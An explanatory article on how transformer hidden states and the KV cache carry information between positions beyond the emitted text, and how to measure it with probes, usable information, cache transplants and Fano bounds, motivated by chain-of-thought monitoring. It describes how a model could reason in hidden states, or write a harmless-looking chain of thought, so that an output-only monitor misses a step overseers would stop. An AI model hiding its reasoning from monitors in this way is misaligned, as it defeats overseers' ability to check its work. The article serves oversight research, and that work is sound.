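# Measuring the information language models carry between positions beyond their emitted text

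## How information reaches later tokens in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks one piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which earlier text influences later text in two ways. The first is through the visible text, because what follows depends on the words already written. The second is internal. The network computes long lists of numbers at every word, and its later steps can directly access many of them.

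People who oversee AI systems mostly read what the systems write and don't see the numbers computed inside them. Researchers can partly measure how much information passes through these numbers, but understanding the measurements requires knowing which numbers reach which positions. For example, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3, a large model whose weights anyone can download, questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" To answer correctly, the model has to recall that Mozart died at 35 and add 93 to get 128.

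### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Before the network runs, software splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token takes up one position in the sequence. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. At this stage, the vector at "Mozart" depends only on that word and, in some designs, its position in the sequence.

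The embeddings feed into a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a smaller network that works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how these parts fit together in terms that researchers still use. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it, so a layer's contribution stays available to the layers above unless one of them cancels it. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so the vector at "died" can hold much more information than the word itself.

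### How attention moves information between positions

Only attention moves information between positions, because an MLP at one position has no access to any other. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". If the Mozart question ends with the prompt "Answer:", a model without attention would have to predict the answer from the colon alone.

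Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At position i, a head multiplies the residual stream xᵢ by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. It takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at each position j, and softmax turns these scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one over j. These weights determine how much the head draws from each position's value, which holds the information it passes on. The head then sums the weighted values, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

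GPT-3 and today's chatbots are decoder-only transformers, so each position i draws only on itself and earlier positions (j ≤ i). The stream at "Mozart" therefore cannot contain any information about the 93 that comes later. The model can combine the two numbers only at or after the position of "93", for instance at the colon.

In a simplified account of the run, attention brings "Mozart" and "age" together at "died", and a middle layer at that position or a later one adds a vector that represents 35. Attention at the colon collects that vector along with the 93, and higher layers add the two numbers. Brauer and colleagues found much the same order in a related task, a short chain of equations. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer immediately, it resolved the whole chain in a single pass at the answer position, with the operands appearing in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. Only a modest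 share of the attention at that position went to the question itself, peaking at 15.8% in layer 40, while some 70–90% went to the instructions and worked examples at the top of the prompt.

### The KV cache

A position never draws on later ones, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Software therefore computes them once, for every layer and position, and stores them in the KV cache. When the network processes a new token, it computes a query, a key and a value for that token alone and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. Earlier queries aren't stored because each position uses only its own.

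Without a cache, the network would have to reprocess the entire sequence for every new token, and it would compute the same keys and values apart from rounding. The cache saves this work without adding a new route for information, but it does show where information passes internally between positions. A model's hidden states consist of the residual stream, the keys and the values, and later positions read only the keys and values.

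### Sampling

The residual stream at the colon is complete once the top layer has added its output. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software then samples a token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities, or in some settings takes the most likely one. Suppose that 128 and 127 are single tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. If the software draws 128, the text includes 128 but doesn't show how probable 127 was.

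The sampled token then takes the next position in the sequence. The network looks up its embedding, as it did for the words of the question, and processes it starting from the bottom layer.

Sampling also affects what training can do to each route. Training changes a model's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the result. A choice between the tokens 127 and 128 can't change by a small amount, so no gradient passes from the input of one run of the network back to the output of the run before it, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Gradients do pass through keys and values, and Sheffield and colleagues note that training constantly adjusts the middle of a transformer so that its vectors become more useful to later positions. Ordinary training therefore directly improves a model's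 internal messages to its own later steps, but it can improve the choice of words only by rewarding or imitating whole tokens.

### The two channels

The text channel is the influence that earlier positions have through the identity of their tokens, and the hidden-state channel is the influence they have through the vectors the network computed there. The two are easy to confuse because a token's identity also reaches later positions through keys and values, which are computed from a residual stream that begins with the token's embedding. One can distinguish the channels by asking what the information depends on. Suppose the model writes a full stop after a question about either Mozart or Schubert. The full stop is the same token in both cases, but its keys and values differ because attention has already mixed information from the question into them.

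Suppose now that the model does not answer at once and writes "35 + 93 = 128" after the colon. Three of the passes through the network look like this:

| Token entering at the bottom layer | What attention can read in the cache | Token sampled at the top |
|---|---|---|
| ":" (end of the prompt) | Keys and values for the whole question | 35 |
| "35" | The same, plus those at the colon, where the layers have already worked out 35 and perhaps part of the sum | + |
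| "=" | All of these, plus those at "35", "+" and "93" | 128 |

In the second row, the number 35 is available to later positions both as a visible token and in the keys and values at the colon, where the network computed it before emitting that token. The final 128 may depend on either copy or on both, and the printed line would be the same in each case.

### Why text is the only way back down

The copies differ in which layers can use them. Suppose that layer 40 at the colon is the first to produce the vector for 35. Layer 41 at the colon computes its keys and values from a stream that now includes this vector, and layer 41 at later positions reads them. The information can enter a later position's stream only at layer 41 or above, because layers 1 to 40 read keys and values that were computed at the colon before the vector existed. The top layer's output feeds only the next-token probabilities,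 since no layer above it turns that output into keys and values.

The written token "35" has no such limit. It enters at the embedding, and every layer from the first upwards can build on it.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, drew this as a flow diagram that much of the later discussion relies on. Its columns are positions and its rows are layers. Arrows lead up each column and from each column to the ones on its right. Blue arrows lead from the top of one column to the bottom of the next, through the sampled token. The diagram marks one node at a late layer and another at an earlier layer further to the right, and information can flow from the first to the second only through a blue arrow. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, redrew the diagram and summarized the rule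 by saying that hidden paths can go only "up" or "right".

A hidden path never returns to a lower layer, so its length is limited by the number of layers. In a model with 96 layers, no hidden path passes through more than 96 of them, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Ten passes linked by sampled tokens can put 960 layers in series. The limit applies to sequential steps and not to the total amount of work, because the network can do many computations in parallel, at many positions, within the same 96 layers.

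All of this applies to the standard design. Some newer models run their hidden states through the same layers several times. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra is one of them.

### Written reasoning, and what a reader of it sees

The line "35 + 93 = 128" is a very short chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Hashim compares a CoT to a note that the model writes to itself to carry a thought further than one pass allows. Researchers first got models to write CoTs by asking for them in the prompt. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones, usually by rewarding a correct final answer without grading the reasoning.

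Korbak and colleagues use the flow diagram to derive what they call the externalized reasoning property, which combines two claims. The first, that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task needs enough sequential steps, follows from the architecture. The second, that people can by default understand the chain of thought, is an observation about current models, which learned from human text and tend to keep using words in their ordinary senses. Korbak and colleagues add that even when both claims hold, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and that part may look harmless while the part that matters stays in the hidden states.

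The Mozart question is much too simple to require written reasoning. DeepSeek V3 answered 54% of such questions correctly without any. Its replies contained only a number, but a model that works out the answer, and has not memorised it, must represent Mozart's age at some point before answering.

An output-only monitor is a person or model that judges an AI system only from its actions and emitted text. Emitted text means every token the model has sampled, including any chain of thought. The monitor does not see hidden states, such as the residual stream and the cache, or the probabilities of tokens that were not sampled. Overseers are usually in this position. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as common practice to have one language model review another's actions, chain of thought,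 or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that see only actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors with access to the reasoning.

Anyone who relies on a monitor that reads a model's emitted text needs to know how much of the information the model uses at later positions in a given task reaches those positions through hidden states and could not be had from the text. If the amount is small, reading the text comes close to following the model's work, but if it is large, the model could decide on a step its overseers would have stopped and write nothing that reveals it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reason to expect the amount to grow. In its experiments, models that got better at predicting text also got better at reasoning without writing anything down, and some architecture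 changes had the same effect.

Anyone who has the model's weights and the full sequence of tokens, including the prompt, can run the network again and recompute the entire cache. This makes it hard to define which information "could not be had from the emitted text."

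## Choosing which quantity to measure

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A target Y with 16 equally likely values has an entropy H(Y) of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, because identifying the value takes four yes-or-no questions. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is the average number of bits by which seeing a signal Z reduces that uncertainty. The conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, Z), is the average reduction for a reader who already has T.

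This measure is zero for the hidden-state channel in every standard transformer, whatever the target, even though it looks like the right tool. Here T is the whole text, including the prompt, Z is the KV cache, and Y is the target, which is whatever an overseer wants to find out, such as the answer the model is working towards.

### Why the standard measure gives zero

Sampling adds no uncertainty about Z, because T already contains the sampled tokens. A reader with the weights can therefore recompute Z from T and learns nothing more from seeing Z.

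The data-processing inequality states that no computation f on a signal T can raise its mutual information with any other variable Y: I(Y; f(T)) ≤ I(Y; T). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied it to BERT, an early language model from Google, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so they questioned whether looking for grammar in the vectors made sense.

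Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, made a similar argument about the KV cache and tested it on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with a cache, then 30 without one, reprocessing the entire text at every step. The software always took the most likely token. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

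### What rounding changes

The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Software that builds a cache token by token adds numbers in a different order from software that processes the whole text at once. Most models run in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three significant digits.

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached and cache-free generation on three models. In a 16-bit format, the two texts differed somewhere within 128 tokens in all 31,500 pairs of runs. In a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, no token changed. The 100% figure deserves some caution because the two sets of next-token probabilities were nearly a hundred times further apart in the main runs, by the paper's measure, than in its 16-bit control runs, where only about 1% of tokens changed.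 Something besides rounding may have contributed, and once two texts differ, their later probabilities are no longer comparable.

Lorup (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 200 difficult science questions by writing three lines of reasoning, merging them and then giving an answer. At the start of the merge, Lorup kept the cache that the model had built while writing, and built a second one by processing the same tokens in a single pass. Repeating either procedure always gave identical results. But in a 16-bit format, the two caches led to different continuations on 166 of the 200 questions and different final answers on 49. In a 32-bit format, they led to identical text.

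The continuations first differed a median of 88 tokens in, so a 30-token test like Qasim and colleagues' would have missed most of these cases. The differences barely affected accuracy, with 93 correct answers from one kind of cache and 95 from the other.

There is good evidence that the gap comes from the order of the arithmetic and not from hidden content. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) studied estimates of how much a single token contributes to a correct answer, which are made by returning to a point in the text and generating new continuations from it. Reprocessing the text changed the sign of the estimate 14 to 28 percentage points more often than resuming from the original cache a second time. When Matteson switched to routines that always add numbers in the same order, every difference disappeared.

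The text, the weights and the order of the arithmetic determine the cache. Whether the rounding errors count as information depends on the target. The errors carry no information about Mozart's age plus 93, so for that target the conditional mutual information is still zero. But if the target is the exact wording of the model's next paragraph, a 16-bit cache can contain information that the text lacks. Anyone who measures an effect of hidden states should therefore first check how much results vary between caches built from the same text. Matteson found that, on ordinary software, even two identical batches of requests produced different results for 9–23% of the estimates.

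### Information beyond the span's own tokens

A researcher can get a useful quantity in three ways: by withholding part of the text from the reader, by limiting what the reader can compute, or by changing the hidden states and observing what the model does.

The first option concerns a span, meaning a stretch of consecutive positions such as a row of dots. Let S be the tokens in the span and Z the hidden states at those positions. The reader gets S and Z but not the prompt. Quantity (a) is

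I(Y; Z | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, Z).

For the full stop after a question about Mozart or Schubert, (a) counts what the hidden states reveal about which composer the question named.

Pimentel and colleagues defined a similar quantity, the gain. It is how much more information a word's vector, computed from the whole sentence, gives about the word's grammatical role than the word alone does. They estimated it by training probes, small models that predict a target from hidden states. Some estimates were negative, such as −0.13 bits for parts of speech in Turkish. The true gain can't be negative, but an estimate can be, because it is the difference between the errors of two imperfect probes.

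The bigger problem is that (a) may reflect the prompt more than the model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors at the last position. The proof requires smooth arithmetic, and the paper notes that rounding to a few levels could break it, but billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers a text from the hidden states at all its positions. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the computed state matches the observed one.

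The states at a span therefore identify the prompt in principle. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that only one text is correct and that the difficulty is in computing it. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the prompt from the hidden states at the dots and solve the problem from scratch, so (a) would equal all the information the prompt gives about the target.

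The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers networks with random weights. An untrained network that can't add would therefore score as high on (a) as a trained one that can. In practice, researchers measure how much of (a) a probe with limited abilities can extract.

### Usable information beyond the full text

The second option gives the reader the full text but limits what it can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. By Shannon's measure, they contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted messages do, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. No actual reader can do that, so decryption makes the messages far more useful.

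Their definition begins with a class of readers V, which they call a predictive family. Each reader f takes a signal x and assigns a probability f(y | x) to every possible value y of the target. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average error that any reader in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(y | x).

The average runs over pairs of signals and true target values. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a limit that readers may only approach.) The usable information, or V-information, is the drop in this error when the readers get to see the signal:

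I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information, where V is the set of allowed readers, can't be negative because Xu and colleagues require that readers be able to ignore the signal. If V contains every possible reader, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

With a narrower class, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. This makes the measure suitable for hidden states. A transformer's layers add no facts to the prompt, but they can work out a sum in it and store the answer in a form that a simple reader can extract. A representation can also have high total information but little usable information if it encodes the target in a highly nonlinear way, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

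To measure what the states add to the text, one needs a conditional version. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied it. With T as the full text, including the prompt, quantity (b) is

I_V(Z → Y | T) = H_V(Y | T) − H_V(Y | T, Z).

The conditional measure requires training two readers from the same class. One gets the text and a blank in place of the states, and the other gets the text and the states. Earlier studies had usually trained one reader on each signal separately and subtracted the scores. Subtraction gives too low a figure if the two signals reveal different things about the target. Hewitt and colleagues measured what the second layer of ELMo, an older language model, revealed about parts of speech beyond the word itself. Subtracting separate scores gave 0.16 bits, and the conditional measure gave 0.20 bits.

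The result depends heavily on V, the class of readers. A reader with unlimited computation gains nothing from the states beyond the text, because it can compute them from the text. A very weak reader may also gain nothing, because it can't use either the text or the states. For readers between these extremes, (b) can be large, so a figure in bits is hard to interpret without a description of the readers.

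Choosing a poor reader of text can also make (b) look large. For example, a linear function of the raw tokens can't work out Mozart's age plus 93, but almost any chatbot can. For oversight, it makes sense to choose a class of readers that includes the monitor people would actually use. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies usable information to such monitors. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can outperform one that reads only the output, even if the chain of thought contains less information in Shannon's sense, because the written steps spell out reasoning that the monitor couldn't do itself.

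### The causal effect of changing the states

Quantities (a) and (b) describe what a reader could learn from the hidden states, but they don't establish whether the model uses them. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, explain why passive observation can't show this. A copy of a variable adds no information once the original is known, even if the copy drives the outcome. Similarly, the KV cache is a function of the text, so its mutual information with the answer given the text is zero, yet the model can't produce an answer without the keys and values.

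The remedy is to intervene. Let A be the model's answer, and let P(A | do(Z = z), T = t) be the probabilities of its possible values when a researcher sets the states at the span to z and leaves every token of the text t in place. The word "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to an observation. Quantity (c) is the change in the answer's probabilities when the researcher replaces the original states z with other states z′. For one particular answer a, it is

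P(A = a | do(Z = z′), T = t) − P(A = a | do(Z = z), T = t).

The replacement usually comes from another run of the model, in a procedure known as a transplant.

Some purposes call for a figure in bits. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets out a measure by Ay and Polani called information flow. Adapted to this case, with q(z) as the probability of inserting the states z, it is

Σ_z q(z) Σ_a P(a | do(z), t) log₂ [ P(a | do(z), t) / Σ_z′ q(z′) P(a | do(z′), t) ].

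The flow is the mutual information between the states the researcher inserts and the answer the model gives. A flow of zero means the answer's probabilities are the same whichever states are inserted.

The researcher has to choose q. A fixed text produces only one set of states, and if q allows only that set, the flow is zero again. The replacements must therefore come from runs with different prompts, so the researcher combines a text with states it would never produce. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence a variable has, given the values it normally takes, from the influence it could have if someone set it to rare values. Transplants measure something closer to the second, and different sets of donor runs can give different figures.

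Averaging can also hide an effect. Janzing and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 if exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. Changing the result of the first flip always changes the outcome, but averaged over the second flip, the outcome is 1 half the time however the first coin lands. The same could happen if a change in the hidden states pushed the answer up for some prompts and down for others. Measuring the size of the effect for each prompt before averaging is therefore safer.

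### An invented example with 16 values

Suppose a prompt gives a long number and asks for the remainder after division by 16. The model writes eight dots and then its answer. All 16 remainders are equally likely, so the initial uncertainty is 4 bits. The correct answer here is 11.

Suppose the readers can use the prompt to work out the remainder after division by 4, which depends only on the last two digits, but not the remainder after division by 16. From the hidden states at the dots, they can tell which of the eight pairs 0–1, 2–3, and so on up to 14–15 contains the answer.

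| What the reader sees | Values it can't rule out | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Dots only | All 16 | 4 bits |
| Dots and their hidden states | 10, 11 | 1 bit |
| Prompt and dots (text only) | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2 bits |
| Prompt, dots and hidden states (text plus state) | 11 | 0 bits |

For (a), the reader doesn't have the prompt, and the states lower the reader's uncertainty from 4 bits to 1, so the reader measures 3 bits. The exact value of (a) is 4 bits, because an unlimited reader could recover the long number from the states and do the division.

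For (b), both readers have the prompt. The text-only reader has 2 bits of uncertainty left and the text-plus-state reader has none, so (b) is 2 bits. Subtracting separate scores would have given only 1 bit, since the states alone provide 3 bits and the text alone provides 2. The subtraction should remove only the information that the states share with the text, but it removes everything the text provides.

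Measuring (c) requires an experiment on the model. Suppose a researcher replaces the states at the dots with those from a donor run where the answer was 6, and leaves the long number in the prompt unchanged. If the model now answers 6, it is relying on the states at the dots. If it still answers 11, it may be working out the remainder from the prompt only when it answers. With donor runs spread evenly over the 16 remainders, the information flow would be 4 bits if the answer always followed the donor and zero if it never changed, but the table would be the same in either case.

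### How the three quantities can disagree

If a more capable monitor can divide by 16, it can work out the answer from the prompt, and (b) falls to zero. The states at the dots have not changed, so the probe without the prompt still finds 3 bits. This means (a) can be large even when the monitor misses nothing. The Mozart question is probably an example, since a competent monitor could answer it from the prompt.

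Both (a) and (b) can be large while (c) is zero if the states contain the answer in a readable form but the model never uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between available information, the mutual information between the correct value and the hidden state, and used information, the mutual information between the correct value and the model's output. The ratio of used to available information is low if the state contains the answer but the output doesn't reflect it. However, "used" information is still a correlation. In the invented example, it would be high whenever the model answered correctly, even if the model had ignored the dots and worked from the prompt.

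Conversely, a large (c) doesn't prove that the states are passing on anything an overseer would want to know. Lorup swapped complete caches between runs with identical tokens. The caches differed only in how the software had built them, which introduced rounding errors that carry no information about the question. Yet in all 24 selected cases where the continuations had differed, the model went on to write the text that belonged to the inserted cache. A later version of the model did the same in 43 out of 43 cases.

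A large (b) and a large (c) for the same content should worry someone who relies on an output-only monitor. The model's answer then depends on information in the states that the monitor can't get from the text. A large (b) alone could come from information the model never uses, and (c) can be large even when the monitor already has the information.

| Question | Quantity | Method |
|---|---|---|
| What do the hidden states at a span reveal that its tokens don't? | (a) Mutual information between target and states, given the span's tokens | Train probes on the states without the prompt, and compare them with readers that see only the span's tokens |
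| What could a particular kind of monitor learn from the states that it can't get from the full text? | (b) Conditional usable information, for a stated class of readers | Train readers of the same class on the full text, with and without the states |
| Does the model's answer depend on the states when the tokens stay the same? | (c) Change in the answer's probabilities, or information flow in bits | Transplant cached keys and values from other runs, and compare the effect with a swap between two caches of the same text |

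## Upper and lower bounds on what hidden states can carry

Measuring any of the three quantities takes trained readers or interventions on a model. Some bounds are much easier to get, from a model's configuration or a simple error rate, but they can be very far apart. For a single position in a mid-sized model, storage gives an upper bound of about a million bits, while a probing experiment with 16 possible answers can establish a lower bound of at most four bits.

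### Raw capacity

A token drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits. For a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens, about the size of DeepSeek V3's, that is 17 bits. Most tokens carry less, because a reader can partly predict them from the text so far.

The equivalent upper bound for hidden states is the count of stored numbers times the bits in each. According to the published configuration of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each of its 32 layers caches eight keys and eight values per position, each a vector of 128 numbers. That makes 32 × 16 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per position, or 1,048,576 bits in a 16-bit format. One position in the cache can therefore hold about 62,000 times as many bits as one token.

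This ceiling assumes that every number varies independently and that a reader can distinguish all its possible values. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of software tools into vectors for AI agents, uses a more careful formula in which the capacity of m vectors is m × d_eff × log₂ B. Here d_eff is the effective number of independent coordinates and B is the number of distinguishable levels in each. d_eff can be much smaller than the vector's dimension, and B can be much smaller than the number of values the numeric format allows.

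The text also sets a tighter upper bound. It determines the cache (apart from rounding), so the cache can't contain more information than the text does. After 100 tokens, that is at most 1,700 bits, even though the last position alone has room for a million. The storage limit at one position would matter only after about 62,000 tokens.

We can't infer much from either ceiling about how much information a model uses. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates, by the same arithmetic, that the 110 to 281 bits an agent needs to remember in one benchmark would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. But that requires a perfect code, which is useless to a language model that can't decode it, so the number of tokens needed in practice depends on which wordings the model can reliably read.

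### How much text fits in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can read from a single vector. They put a separate trainable vector in front of each text, where a token's embedding would normally go. They left the model's weights unchanged and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted the text correctly.

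Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of old books from one vector, with a token accuracy of at least 99%. For random sequences of words, the maximum was 792 tokens. The maximum is higher for books because the model can already predict much of their text. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured the information gain, which is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total prediction error on the text. The gain was about 4,900 bits for the books, 4,800 for recent fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, so the model could use about 7% of the raw capacity.

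The limit depended on how unpredictable a text was and hardly at all on its length. If the model's total error on a text was below its usual gain, it could reproduce the whole text from the vector. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 of them.

However, the 99% threshold hides a problem, because the model was given the correct preceding tokens at every step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the test at 1,568 tokens and found 99.96% accuracy under those conditions, but only 40% on average when the model had to continue from its own output. In failed runs, the errors tend to fall on the first or second token, and one wrong token there makes the rest of the output go wrong. They then lengthened the text one token at a time until the model could no longer reproduce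 it perfectly. This gave an average of 1,438 tokens and a gain of about 4,400 bits, so the original estimate of capacity was not far off.

But a model that can recite a text from a vector can't necessarily use what the text contains. When Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector before multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell, even with the original text still in the prompt. When the model had to write its answers, its performance collapsed almost entirely. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored performance. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model into producing the right tokens but doesn't give it content it can use.

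The 4,900-bit figure is not an estimate of how much information a model's hidden states carry between positions. An optimizer with access to the target text produced these vectors, whereas a model has to compute its hidden states in a single pass. The vectors also enter at the bottom layer, where a standard transformer accepts only token embeddings.

### Fano's inequality

A lower bound requires evidence that information can be recovered from the states. The simplest evidence is a probe's accuracy, which Fano's inequality converts into a lower bound in bits. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe the inequality as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving a task impossible, and arguably the most versatile.

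Suppose the target Y has M equally likely values, and a probe that sees the hidden states Z guesses wrong with probability ε. Someone who knows the guess can find Y in two steps. They first ask whether the guess is right. The answer is worth at most h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits. If the guess is wrong, they still have to identify one of the other M − 1 values, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The second step is necessary only a fraction ε of the time, so

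H(Y | Z) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1).

Subtracting this from the initial uncertainty, log₂ M, gives the lower bound:

I(Y; Z) ≥ log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1).

For a target with 16 values, such as the remainders in the earlier example, the bound works out as follows.

| Probe accuracy | Minimum information in the states |
|---|---|
| 6.25% (chance) | 0 bits |
| 50% | 1.05 bits |
| 75% | 2.21 bits |
| 95% | 3.52 bits |
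| 100% | 4 bits |

The bound holds for any probe if the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on and allows for sampling error. A poor probe only makes the bound lower. The states can carry much more information than the bound. In the earlier example, the states at the dots carried 3 bits, because they revealed which pair of values contained the answer. A probe that picks one value from the pair is right half the time, and Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of only 1.05 bits.

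*Attention Deficits in Language Models* attributes the missing 1.95 bits to how the probe's mistakes are distributed. The inequality is exact if the probe is equally reliable whatever it guesses and its mistakes are spread evenly over all the other values. Here, a wrong guess leaves only one candidate instead of 15. A probe that outputs probabilities would assign 50% to each value in the pair. Its average error would be 1 bit, and subtracting that from 4 bits gives the correct 3.

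When the span contains only dots and the probe doesn't see the prompt, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on quantity (a), the information in the states beyond the span's own tokens. The conditional version of the inequality can't do the same for the information beyond the full text. If the text determines the answer, H(Y | T) is zero and the bound is useless. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the conditional version in the opposite direction, to show that some errors are unavoidable if a question requires more bits than the model extracts. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) similarly bounds how often any reader can recover a speaker's meaning from text alone.

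### Why samples can't certify large values

Fano's inequality suits a target with a known set of values. Researchers may also want to know how much the states at one position reveal about something less tidy, such as the states 50 tokens later. For this they often use variational estimators, which train a neural network called a critic to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. One widely used estimator, MINE, looks for the critic T that maximizes

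(average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

With unlimited data and a perfect critic, MINE's estimate equals the mutual information. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested MINE alongside several alternatives, including InfoNCE, in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. In InfoNCE, the critic tries to pick the true partner from K candidates. The estimate can't exceed log₂ K, so with 1,024 candidates it is at most 10 bits, even if the true mutual information is higher.

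MINE has no such ceiling, but its second term is hard to estimate from a sample. A shuffled pair that happens to match very well gets a high score T, and e^T can be so large for that pair that it dominates the average. If such pairs are rare enough, the sample will contain none of them and the estimate will be too high. Any method that guarantees a lower bound has to allow for these unseen pairs.

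*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that sample size limits every method of estimating a lower bound on mutual information. If a method's bound is valid at least 99% of the time for any data distribution, then, given N samples (at least 50), the bound will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a million samples can certify at most about 47 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take some 90 trillion samples.

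The proof works by constructing a second distribution that looks the same in a sample. Suppose N draws from a very large set are all different. They could as easily have come from a pool of a few times N² values, because N draws from a pool of that size would probably contain no repeats either. The entropy of the smaller pool is only about 2 ln N, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. Since the procedure must be right about the smaller pool, and samples from the two look the same, it has to return a small number for both. The MINE paper had claimed that far fewer samples were enough for an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

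The theorem applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution, but in an experiment on hidden states the researcher can often choose the distribution. Suppose each prompt contains a random 100-bit string, and a probe recovers the entire string from the hidden states in all 1,000 tests. With 99% confidence, the probe's error rate is below 0.5%, so by Fano's inequality the states contain more than 99 bits about the string. A thousand tests are enough because the researcher knows that the string has 100 bits of entropy.

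When the distribution is unknown, researchers can use estimators that don't guarantee a bound. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's error from the first's. The result may be too high or too low, but it can reach large values with a practical amount of data. Newer estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, also avoid the ceiling. Foresti and colleagues found that no type of estimator was best in every test. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that neural estimators can be reliable up to about 10 bits if the two signals are related through only a few underlying dimensions. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and researchers are usually still trying to find out whether a few of them account for the relationship.

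### Tracking information about future tokens

Another way to make the problem manageable is to simplify the hidden states first. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Internal Planning in Language Models* to find out how far ahead a model's states relate to what it will write. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, to replace each block of hidden states with one code from a fixed list. They could then estimate the mutual information between two blocks by counting how often each pair of codes occurred together.

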